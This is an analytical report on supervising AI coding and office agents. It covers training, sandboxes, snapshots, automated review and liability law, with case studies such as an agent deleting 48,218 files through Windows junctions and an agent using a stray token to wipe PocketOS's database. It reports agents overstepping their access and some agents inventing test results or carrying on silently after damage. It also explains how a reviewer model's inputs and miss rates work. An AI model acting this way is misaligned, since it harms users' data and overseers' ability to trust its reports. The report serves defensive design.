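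### Frequent decisions and rare ones

Training seems to work better for decisions that people make often and soon see the results of than for rare events that look routine.

| Decision | How often people face it | When a mistake shows | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improving a poor prompt (Clerc and colleagues) | Several times an hour | Within seconds | Follow-up questions doubled, two days later |
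| Running a textile plant (Bloom and colleagues) | Every day | Within days, in the plant's records | Productivity up 17% in a year |
| Recognising a phishing email (Ho and colleagues) | About once a month in the drills | At once in a drill, often never in a real attack | 1.7 points fewer clicks over eight months |
| Avoiding a serious crash (Roberts and Kwan) | Rarely | At once, but too late | No evidence of fewer crashes |

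People who supervise agents get frequent feedback on some decisions and little on others. Someone who gives an agent five tasks a day will find out more than 1,000 times a year whether their instructions produced what they wanted. The same person may see a dangerous approval prompt only a few times a year. Approving it may have no visible result for weeks, while every harmless approval reinforces the habit of clicking yes. By this reasoning, courses should improve how people write instructions more than how they handle approvals. Granting access is more like approval, since giving an agent a folder it doesn't need usually causes no trouble.

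Several cases don't fit the pattern well. The phishing drills gave immediate feedback to anyone who clicked and still achieved little, so quick feedback isn't enough if people close the page. The role-playing tutorial helped people with a single encounter they had no chance to practise, though they had finished the lesson only minutes earlier. If the pattern held, the GPT-4 overview would have had no effect on consultants doing the misleading task, but it may have made them do worse, possibly because a course that teaches people to get more out of a tool can also teach them to rely on it.

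The amount of training could also explain the difference. The textile plants received months of help, while most hospital employees who saw a training page left within seconds. None of these trials compared frequent and rare decisions after equal hours of training, so the idea that frequency matters is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

### Practice inside the product

An agent's builder could stage rare events so that users see them more often. A new user's first job might use a folder of invented files, and the agent would ask to delete the wrong one. If the user approved, the product would immediately show what would have been lost. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot exercise, in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a chatbot. According to Somers, two of the researchers on the consulting study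 also recommend an onboarding period in which workers get feedback on their performance. Judging by the hospital's completion rates, most people would probably skip an optional link, so the rehearsal should be part of setting up the agent.

A new user's agent could also gain privileges in stages, as new drivers do. It might at first work only on copies of files, then change files in one chosen folder, and only later delete files or send messages. These limits would protect even a user who learned nothing, but only while they lasted.

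People may accept limits on agents more readily for some jobs than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students, most of them new to delegating to agents, complete five tasks with OpenClaw. The students gave it wide freedom to find files and plan a schedule, but for an email to a professor, they rated their wish to be asked first at an average of 4.65 out of 5. They also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success.

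Deciding when to lift a limit is harder. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that an agent could infer its limits from what the user has previously approved and interrupted. That would save effort, but people who approve almost everything would soon have an agent that can do almost anything. Counting completed tasks is no better, since it measures use rather than judgement. A product could instead lift a limit after the user had refused several staged requests, spread over some weeks so that the user couldn't pass by being alert for one afternoon. The rise in crashes among 18-year-olds is a reason to keep monitoring what happens after the last limit is lifted.

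### A trial of a short course

An employer about to give agents to 4,800 office workers could test whether a short course prevents harm. Half of the workers, chosen at random, would take a two-hour course on setting limits, granting access, reading approval prompts and checking results. The rest would take an unrelated two-hour course, so that both groups lost the same working time. Half of each group would start with staged privileges and half with the agent's ordinary settings, so that the employer could compare training, design and the two together. The trial would last a year, with no refresher course.

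The main outcome would be the share of people whose agent caused a serious loss, such as a file nobody could restore, a confidential message sent to the wrong person or an error that reached a client. Assessors who didn't know which group a worker was in would judge each case. The employer would also count losses per task, because a course that frightened people away from agents could reduce total losses without improving supervision. It would measure time saved and harmless requests refused to assess the downsides of any added caution.

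A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and d is the difference worth detecting. Suppose that 2% of untrained workers would have a serious loss in a year, and the employer wants to know whether the course halves that. Then p is 0.015, d is 0.01 and n is about 2,400, which is why the trial needs 4,800 people. It would need more if the employer assigned whole teams to stop colleagues from passing on tips.

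Testing workers with fake harmful requests would require far fewer people. If untrained workers approve 60% of these requests, about 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 50%. The trial should count the requests workers approve, not just the ones they say look wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), for example, experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings. Sending the fake requests in the first, sixth and twelfth months would also show how fast any benefit fades, and therefore how often the employer would need to repeat the course.

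## Safeguards built into agents, and what they cost

A safeguard built into an agent protects people who have forgotten their training or never had any. But it can slow the agent down, block useful work or miss a harmful action. The loss of 48,218 files in September 2026 is a good case for comparing safeguards, because the developer had already given the kind of instruction a training course would teach.

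### How a cleanup script reached the real files

The developer was using Claude Code on a Windows computer to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. InternetUA reports that the first ten of 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project where Claude could test its fixes without touching the working files.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that Claude found the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script left the junctions intact but followed them to the working project and deleted the files there.

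The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. It also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records a project's history, keeps its data. The developer had no current copy on another machine. Claude reported the mistake only after the script had finished. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the details come from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

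| Moment | What happened | Safeguards that could act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the work | The developer asks for a new mirror and puts the originals off limits | Narrow access, clarifying questions, preview of the plan |
| Before the deletion | Claude writes a script to remove the old mirror | Preview of the effects, automated review |
| During the 103 seconds | The script follows the links into the working project | Sandbox, limit on deletions |
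| Afterwards | Claude reports the mistake | Snapshot, independent check of the files |

### Narrow access and sandboxes

Restricting an agent's access guards against the mistake of giving it more access than the job needs. In a sandbox, the system checks every attempt to open, change or delete a file against a list of permitted folders and blocks any attempt outside them. For the mirror job, Claude had to read the working project to copy it, but needed to write only to the mirror. With those permissions, the script could still have deleted the old mirror's own files, but any attempt to follow a link and delete files outside the mirror would have failed.

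This works only if the system checks where a link leads. A filter that checks a command's wording and not its effect would have classed the script as deleting things inside the mirror. Zhong and colleagues found that such filters contributed to 52 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files.

The developer may not have had a sandbox available. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a component that runs Linux inside Windows and that few novices will have installed.

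A user describes another loss in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The user says the Codex agent wiped about 240 GB from a drive to which they had redirected the standard Windows folders. The redirection may have contributed to the loss, but the report is unverified.

Sandboxes also get in the way. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes stopped people from running tests or building their programs. The product would then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people switched it off.

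A sandbox does not protect the files inside it. Of the reports in which an agent did harm, or someone demonstrated that it could, 42% involved files outside the project folder. Even a perfect barrier around the project would not have prevented the other 58%.

### Snapshots, undo and delayed sending

The system saves a snapshot of the files before each command, so the user or the agent can go back to it if nobody catches a mistake in time. Staging goes further by holding the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, while the agent works on what looks like the real disk.

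Zhong and colleagues built a file system for Linux, called YoloFS, that does both. After each command, it shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The researchers tried it with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. In eight of them, Claude detected the damage and restored the earlier state without being told to look for it. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder. The user could still have rejected those changes. None of the projects had more than 41 lines of code, so unexpected deletions were probably easier to spot than in a large project.

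Staging would very likely have saved the 48,218 files. Claude recognised its mistake but had no way to reverse it. YoloFS covers the whole disk, so it would have held the deletions wherever the links led. A snapshot of the mirror alone would have preserved only the 7,332 files that nobody needed. Git's history didn't help because it was in a folder the script could reach.

Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A backup would have helped, but an automatic snapshot doesn't depend on anyone remembering to make it. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened in the end, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

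Safeguards for files seem to interfere little with an agent's work. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Accepting changes to more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. The larger burden is on the user, who has to review the changes at the end. A novice may accept a long list without reading it, so the system should keep the old versions for a while after the user accepts the new ones.

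Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a leaked password or a sent email. For email, the nearest equivalent is to hold each outgoing message for a while so that the user can cancel it. Gmail's delay of up to 30 seconds is long enough for someone who has just pressed "send", but not for someone who is at lunch while an agent writes to clients. An hour's delay would give that person a chance to cancel, but it would also hold up urgent messages and work that depends on a reply. No published test seems to have measured how well delayed sending works for agents, so the right delay is a guess.

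### Previewing the plan or its effects

A plan preview lists what the agent intends to do, so the user can correct any misunderstanding of a vague instruction before work starts. For the mirror job, the plan would presumably have been to delete the old mirror, copy the project again, apply the fixes and run the tests. An expert would have approved that plan, because the plan was sound and the mistake was in how the script carried it out.

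A dry run, which works out what a script would delete without deleting anything, would have been more useful. It could have reported that the script was about to remove 55,550 files, including 48,218 from the working project, which even a novice would question. But if the dry run had also mistaken the links for folders, it would have listed every file as part of the mirror, and only the total would have looked odd. A dry run therefore has to show where the files really are.

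Previewing everything would be slow, so builders have to choose when an agent should stop and ask. In Pochampally and colleagues' study of students using OpenClaw, the students' wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email to a professor, but only 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. The lowest score was for checking coursework before submission, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task. There the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before doing anything, whereas an email is irreversible and another person sees it. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't show which of these properties mattered most.

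Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning that a user thinks the agent did the work well but wishes it had waited for approval. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, though most thought the email was adequate or good.

The students had been told to get the email sent, so the agent didn't overreach in the usual sense by sending it. One student acknowledged asking for it to be sent but still wanted to review the text first, in case something needed adding or removing. That seems reasonable, since the student couldn't have approved the wording before the email was written.

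For smaller surprises, an agent may only need to notify the user. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a new file without telling them. The agent should have mentioned the file, but it didn't need their approval.

Previews take time, and an agent often can't preview its later steps because they depend on the results of earlier ones. Letting users choose a setting for each kind of action is also risky. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people faced with too many options may pick settings that are far too loose or too strict. A sensible default would be for the agent to ask before making payments, sending messages, or deleting or overwriting data, which Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists as irreversible actions. With snapshots in place, the agent would seldom need to ask before deleting or overwriting data.

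### Clarifying questions

Clarifying questions also compensate for incomplete instructions, but the agent must first notice that an instruction has more than one reasonable meaning. It then has to ask a question that settles which one the user meant, before it does anything irreversible.

Language models are better at recognising ambiguity than at acting on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identified an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly when given them without that instruction. Background documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given only prompting either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information.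 The paper proposes training models with separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking something useful.

Both of those papers tested question answering, whereas *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take actions. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair was clear, and the agent was supposed to do it. The other differed in one respect, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, and the agent was supposed to ask or refuse. A model scored a point only if it got both tasks right, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero.

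The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models got fewer than half. Some agents acted before objecting. For example, one might cancel a flight and only then find that it couldn't book the replacement the user wanted. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

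Cosmic, a software company, repeats Anthropic's finding that in real use, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. These figures don't show how many of the questions were necessary. The *AgentAbstain* score doesn't either, because a model can fail the clear task for reasons other than asking a needless question. No published study seems to have measured needless questions in everyday work. A study could do so by counting how often the user's answer only confirmed what the agent already planned to do.

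Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. It pays to ask if

chance that the answer prevents a mistake × time the mistake would waste > time to answer.

Suppose answering an agent's question takes one minute. If there is a 1% chance that the answer prevents a mistake that would waste a 480-minute working day, asking saves 4.8 minutes on average and is worthwhile. If the mistake would waste only ten minutes, asking saves six seconds on average, and the agent should guess.

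Claude could have saved the 48,218 files by asking whether to delete only the 614 links or also what they pointed to, but only if it had noticed that the folders were links. Asking what the instruction meant would not have helped, because the instruction was clear.

### Limits on spending, time and deletions

Limits cap the damage an agent can do when someone makes the mistake of leaving it unattended. In Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example, a $50 limit on the user's payment card would have stopped the agent from buying a plane ticket to Japan. The limit should cover total spending on the job, since an agent can also overspend through many small purchases.

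A time limit would have failed in the September case unless it was under two minutes. A limit on deletions could have worked, but the number is hard to choose. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped it within two seconds. But the job required 7,332 deletions, so the same limit would have stopped a correct script too. A limit of 10,000 would have let a correct script finish, but the faulty one could have destroyed at least 2,668 working files before it stopped.

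It would be better for the software to pause at 1,000 files and show the user where they are. A limit that ends the job can leave some files moved and others not, so limits work best alongside snapshots. There seem to be no published measurements of how much harm such limits prevent or how often they interrupt useful work.

### Automated review

Automated review can catch harmful actions that the user doesn't see or would wrongly approve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that among companies' own agents built on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

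In Anthropic's system, the software allows plainly harmless actions, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a second model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, checks each action against a set of rules, and then judges whether the user authorised it. For example, if someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the second model should block it from deleting copies of the code on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

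The reviewer never sees the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. The reviewer also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, because those could include instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file.

The review has two stages. A quick check, which leans towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of safe actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. A slower check reconsidered the flagged actions and cleared most of them, so the whole system blocked only 0.4% of safe actions. But the slower check also cleared some harmful actions, so the whole system missed 17% of real overeager actions, Anthropic's term for overreach, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

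The 17% miss rate means the reviewer missed about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. In Anthropic's newer coding study, from August, the reviewer missed 11% of planted commands, far fewer than people did. An outside test on ambiguous tasks found far more misses.

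A wrong block usually causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason and tries another approach, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and prompts the user. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, a job with 500 of them would have about two wrong blocks. Anthropic says review may slightly increase cost and delay, but Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

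The reviewer would probably have allowed the cleanup script, because it would have seen a request to rebuild the mirror and a script that deleted the old one, which was consistent with the request. It would not have seen any folder listing that revealed the links, since such results are hidden from it. A sharp reviewer might have noticed that the script didn't check for links, but Anthropic acknowledges that risky actions can get through when the system doesn't know enough about the user's computer.

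### Proof instead of a report

Independent proof protects a supervisor who mistakenly trusts the agent's summary. In Zhong and colleagues' reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results. These figures are probably too high because the reports are public complaints. Still, a supervisor can't count on an agent to admit what went wrong, as Claude did in September.

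The product could instead collect evidence that the agent can't change, such as a receipt from the bank, a copy of the message that was sent, or lists of the files before and after the job. For Baude's law notes, such lists would have shown that the syllabus was gone even if Claude had never mentioned it.

In September, a before-and-after comparison would have revealed the loss but not prevented it. It would have needed to check the files themselves. InternetUA reports that Git could still show thousands of file names after their contents were gone, so a check of Git's list might have found nothing missing. Finding the loss quickly still helps, because recovery software works best before new data overwrites the old.

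Someone also has to decide what counts as proof. That is easy for a file count or a payment but hard for a marketing plan, where the only real evidence may be sales figures months later.

### When safeguards annoy, mislead or miss the point

People who lose work to a false alarm have a fair complaint. In *The Wrong Watschenbaum*, Maier (2026) describes how Claude's permissions changed mid-session without warning or explanation, blocking a harmless command to save his work in Git. This is one user's account, and such blocks are probably uncommon, given the 0.4% figure, but an unexplained one can make people distrust the whole system. Anthropic's design gives the agent the reason for a block, and the user should get it too, in plain words, with a way to allow that one action.

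People may turn off a protection altogether if they can't lift it for a single job. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the user had been able to lift the protection for that one job, it would have been back on by then.

A safeguard can also make people feel safer than they are. The mirror was a safeguard meant to keep tests away from the working files, and after ten successful jobs the developer would have had little reason to doubt it. But the 614 links meant it was never really separate from those files. Even testing a safeguard can be dangerous, as the title of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* indicates. Such tests belong on a machine that holds nothing anyone needs.

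Most of these safeguards compare what the agent does with what the user asked for, so they offer little protection when the user asks for the wrong thing. Suppose a user tells the agent to delete a folder they believe is a duplicate, but it is the only copy. The sandbox has to include that folder, the plan matches the request, the reviewer finds clear permission, and the proof confirms that the folder is gone. Only a snapshot helps, because it works even if nobody recognized the mistake at the time. But a snapshot can't undo the junior marketer's bad campaign once it has reached customers.

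## What employers and the law can take over from the user

The person who gives an agent a task at work rarely decides which passwords are stored on the company's computers or whether its backups work. The employer and its suppliers make those decisions, and two losses in 2026 depended on them. In one, an agent deleted a start-up's database. In the other, a television production lost a finished series. Early reports blamed an agent for the second loss, but the broadcaster said the agent had nothing to do with it.

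### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder recounts, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test system (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. A single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume.

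The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

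PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane says nothing warned the company that the token could also delete a database, and that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Railway disputes the second point. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but admits that the product didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane and Railway may both be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens were restricted by project, whereas Crane wanted one restricted by type of action. A token restricted to the live project might still have been able to delete its database.

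Railway kept the backups, and Crane complained that storing them on the volume they were meant to protect defeated their purpose. Railway also had separate disaster copies, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while a reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes.

Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, because the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the website. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the recovery period to deletions made with the command.

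### A lost series and the wrong suspect

In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. Gil (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company. Priestley (2026) also reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 found no AI involvement. The premiere has moved from November to 2027 while the editors recut the season from the raw footage.

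According to TV4, nobody gave an agent access. TV4 gave few details of what the person did, but the claim that an agent deleted the season rests on anonymous sources. The producer kept the backup, and it failed, which TV4's programme director called the big problem. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Passi and Singh borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). It refers to a person who takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

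One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Cooling water was draining out through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water in the core, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had left them without the information they needed and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

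The idea fits PocketOS only in part. Crane had the standing to blame the suppliers in public, and Railway accepted some of that blame. Readers who blamed PocketOS were also partly right, since it had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. But PocketOS could not make Railway's deletions reversible. The car rental firms had the least control, and they had to do the emergency work even though nobody blamed them.

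Blaming "the human factor" at Mastiff draws attention to whoever deleted the files and away from whoever was responsible for the backup. A moral crumple zone also shifts blame onto a person, but it protects an automated system, and there was apparently none here. The first reports show the opposite risk, that an agent can be a convenient thing to blame for a human mistake.

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 is a closer match. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that shows cloud customers their costs. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and stressed that it affected one service in one region.

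Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand. But the engineer may not have set those permissions, which Amazon told the newspaper were "broader … than expected". Employees said that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and that nobody had required the second approval such changes normally need. They also said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. If a change in company rules can prevent a repeat, the company already had much of the control. "User error" may correctly describe the last step but leave out the company's role, which is the more useful part of the explanation.

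### What an employer can set up

An employer can limit access centrally, so that a new recruit doesn't need to know what a token is. Railway, for instance, has a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and reaches only selected projects. Administrators can also restrict a live system so that ordinary staff can send it new versions of a program but can't see its settings.

Separating test and live systems lets agents make mistakes on a disposable system. PocketOS had done this, but the stray token still gave the agent access to the live system. Separation therefore works only if the test machine holds no password or token for the live system. An employer can check by searching test machines for stored credentials, then using one of those machines to try to delete a worthless file on the live system.

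Backups need a similar trial. A television producer could restore one episode to a different machine each month and play it, to check that the backup works before anyone needs it. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. A nightly backup limits the loss to about a day's work, whereas PocketOS had to manage without three months of records until Railway found them.

The employer can also name someone to review an agent's changes before they reach a live system. If 50 employees each have an agent that makes two such changes a day, and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take more than eight hours a day. Because people are poor at catching rare dangers among many harmless requests, a rushed reviewer might not add much. It makes sense to review only the changes that nobody can undo and rely on delays and backups for the rest. A very small company may have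 nobody to spare as a reviewer.

### How banks control tools their staff build

Banks have long had a version of this problem, because their staff build spreadsheets that feed into official figures, a practice they call end-user computing. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, published principles on risk data. It called on banks that rely on spreadsheets to have policies and other effective controls for them, and to apply those controls consistently.

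A bank typically lists its important spreadsheets and gives each one an owner. It restricts who can change the formulas, keeps old versions and has someone other than the builder test the file. The amount of checking depends on what the spreadsheet is for, so a holiday rota gets much less than a calculation of how much capital the bank needs.

It is unclear how much these controls reduce errors, because no public study seems to compare error rates before and after a bank introduced them, and banks have little reason to publish their mistakes. Panko's finding that teams of three caught more spreadsheet errors than individuals supports having a second checker. But JPMorgan's model review group approved the flawed risk model in 2012 after only limited testing, according to the bank's own task force.

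An employer could keep a similar list of the agents its staff use, what each can access and who is responsible for it. The employer would then know which permissions to withdraw when someone changes jobs, and might find a forgotten token before an agent does, though the list wouldn't make an agent more reliable.

### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers, who are roughly the builders, and on deployers. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) and took effect three days later.

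Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must still take measures to support literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Short courses seem to do little to improve rare, dangerous decisions, so guaranteeing a certain level might not have prevented many accidents.

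Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Passi and Singh recommend similar measures in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

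Neither article applies yet. The duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the length of both delays. As of December 2026, the Act therefore requires an ordinary employer to support AI literacy but not to put a competent person in charge of an agent.

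Even after the delay ends, most everyday uses will fall outside both articles, because the high-risk category depends mainly on a system's purpose, not on how much damage it can do. An agent that ranks job applicants will count as high-risk, but one that tidies a recruiter's files generally won't, even if it can delete every document in the department. People who use an agent for purely personal reasons aren't deployers under the Act.

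### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover losses that have already happened. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who suffers damage has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. In difficult technical cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

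The directive could help novices because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse, such as a lapse in concentration. A builder may therefore find it harder to argue that the user should have read the prompt more carefully. A court can still reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault.

The directive covers lost data only if the owner didn't use it for professional purposes, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If someone can restore the data for free, as Baude did, there may be nothing to claim. The table shows in simplified form how the two laws would treat some familiar losses if they happened in the EU with a newly released agent.

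| Loss | Oversight duties in the AI Act | Claim under the new directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent deletes a family's only photos | None | Possible, if the agent was defective |
| An agent deletes a professor's syllabus | None | No, because the data was for work |
| An agent wipes a start-up's database | None | No, because the data was for work |
| An agent buys an unwanted plane ticket | None | No, because the loss is purely financial |
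| An agent ranks job applicants unfairly | From December 2027 | Usually not, because a lost job is a financial loss |

A business that loses its database has to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier, and standard terms often limit the damages it can recover. Consumers may also have rights under contract law.

The United States seems to have no federal statute written specifically for agents. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, or that someone else shares the fault. Because the law covers users as well as developers, a novice whose agent sends a damaging message can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

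Singapore published voluntary guidance on agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, and give users the information and training they need.

### Workarounds, private users and cautious builders

Tight controls may lead staff to use tools their employer hasn't approved. If connecting an agent to a shared folder takes a week of paperwork, someone with a deadline may upload the files to a personal account instead, where the employer can't limit the agent or restore what it deletes. Pressure to use AI, like Amazon's target, makes this more likely. So the approved agent has to be easy to start using, with its limits already in place.

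An employer could test how much its controls drive people away from approved tools by introducing the controls in half of its teams, chosen at random. It would also need to track how much work moved to personal accounts, because counting only the losses on approved tools would make the controls look more effective than they are.

Private users have no employer to do any of this, but their suppliers can do some of it. Railway's 48-hour delay protects every customer, including those who don't know what happened to PocketOS. Abdelwahab acknowledges that many people now use Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more widely than the platform was designed for. Companies that store files, send email or handle payments can also make some actions reversible or slower, whichever agent the customer uses, as Dropbox in effect did for Baude.

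Liability could also make builders withdraw useful functions. A company that had to pay for every lost family photo might stop letting its agent organise photos, which would be a loss to someone with 20 years of them to sort. The new directive reduces that risk by making companies liable only for defective products. Builders can also often keep a function and make it safer, as Railway did when it delayed deletions instead of forbidding them. Payments are harder to reverse, so a cautious builder might well stop letting its agent make them.

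Without liability, whether a company fixes a hazard depends largely on who complains. When antjanlaban lost a volume, a Railway employee pointed to the documentation, but Railway changed the product within days after Crane's account of the same hazard spread online. Liability would give companies a reason to fix hazards that hurt people with no audience. However, the EU's new directive probably wouldn't have helped either customer, since both seem to have lost business data.

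## Does total harm grow as agents improve and users multiply?

Most safeguards make each job safer, but total harm also depends on how many jobs people hand over. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

harmful actions that get through = users × tasks per user × chance that a task leads to a harmful action × share not caught.

Nobody seems to have published an agent's number of users, tasks per user, rate of harmful actions and catch rate together, so this example uses invented numbers for all but the catch rates. Suppose 10 million people each give an agent 20 tasks a week, and one task in 10,000 leads to a harmful action. That makes 20,000 harmful actions a week. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people caught 13.6% of harmful actions and automated review caught 89%. At those rates, about 17,300 harmful actions a week would get past people, and 2,200 would get past automated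 review.

| Invented scenario | Harmful actions a week | Get through if people catch 13.6% | Get through if review catches 89% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20,000 | 17,280 | 2,200 |
| Ten times as many tasks | 200,000 | 172,800 | 22,000 |
| Ten times as many tasks, each a fifth as risky | 40,000 | 34,560 | 4,400 |

Automated review lets through about one-eighth as much harm as human review does, so eightfold growth in use cancels the gain. With ten times as many tasks, automated review lets through more harmful actions than people did at the start. Microsoft reported fifteenfold growth in active agents in one year, although many of those agents may do very little.

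### Why the catch rates don't carry over

The two catch rates show how much total harm depends on checking, but they aren't estimates for everyday use. Real harmful actions often look like part of the job, as the script that deleted 48,218 files did. Both people and automated review would therefore probably miss a larger share of them than of Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands, though people may take more care with their own files.

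The catch rate can also fall as agents improve. If builders fix the most visible mistakes first, the remaining ones will be harder to catch, even if supervisors stay just as careful.

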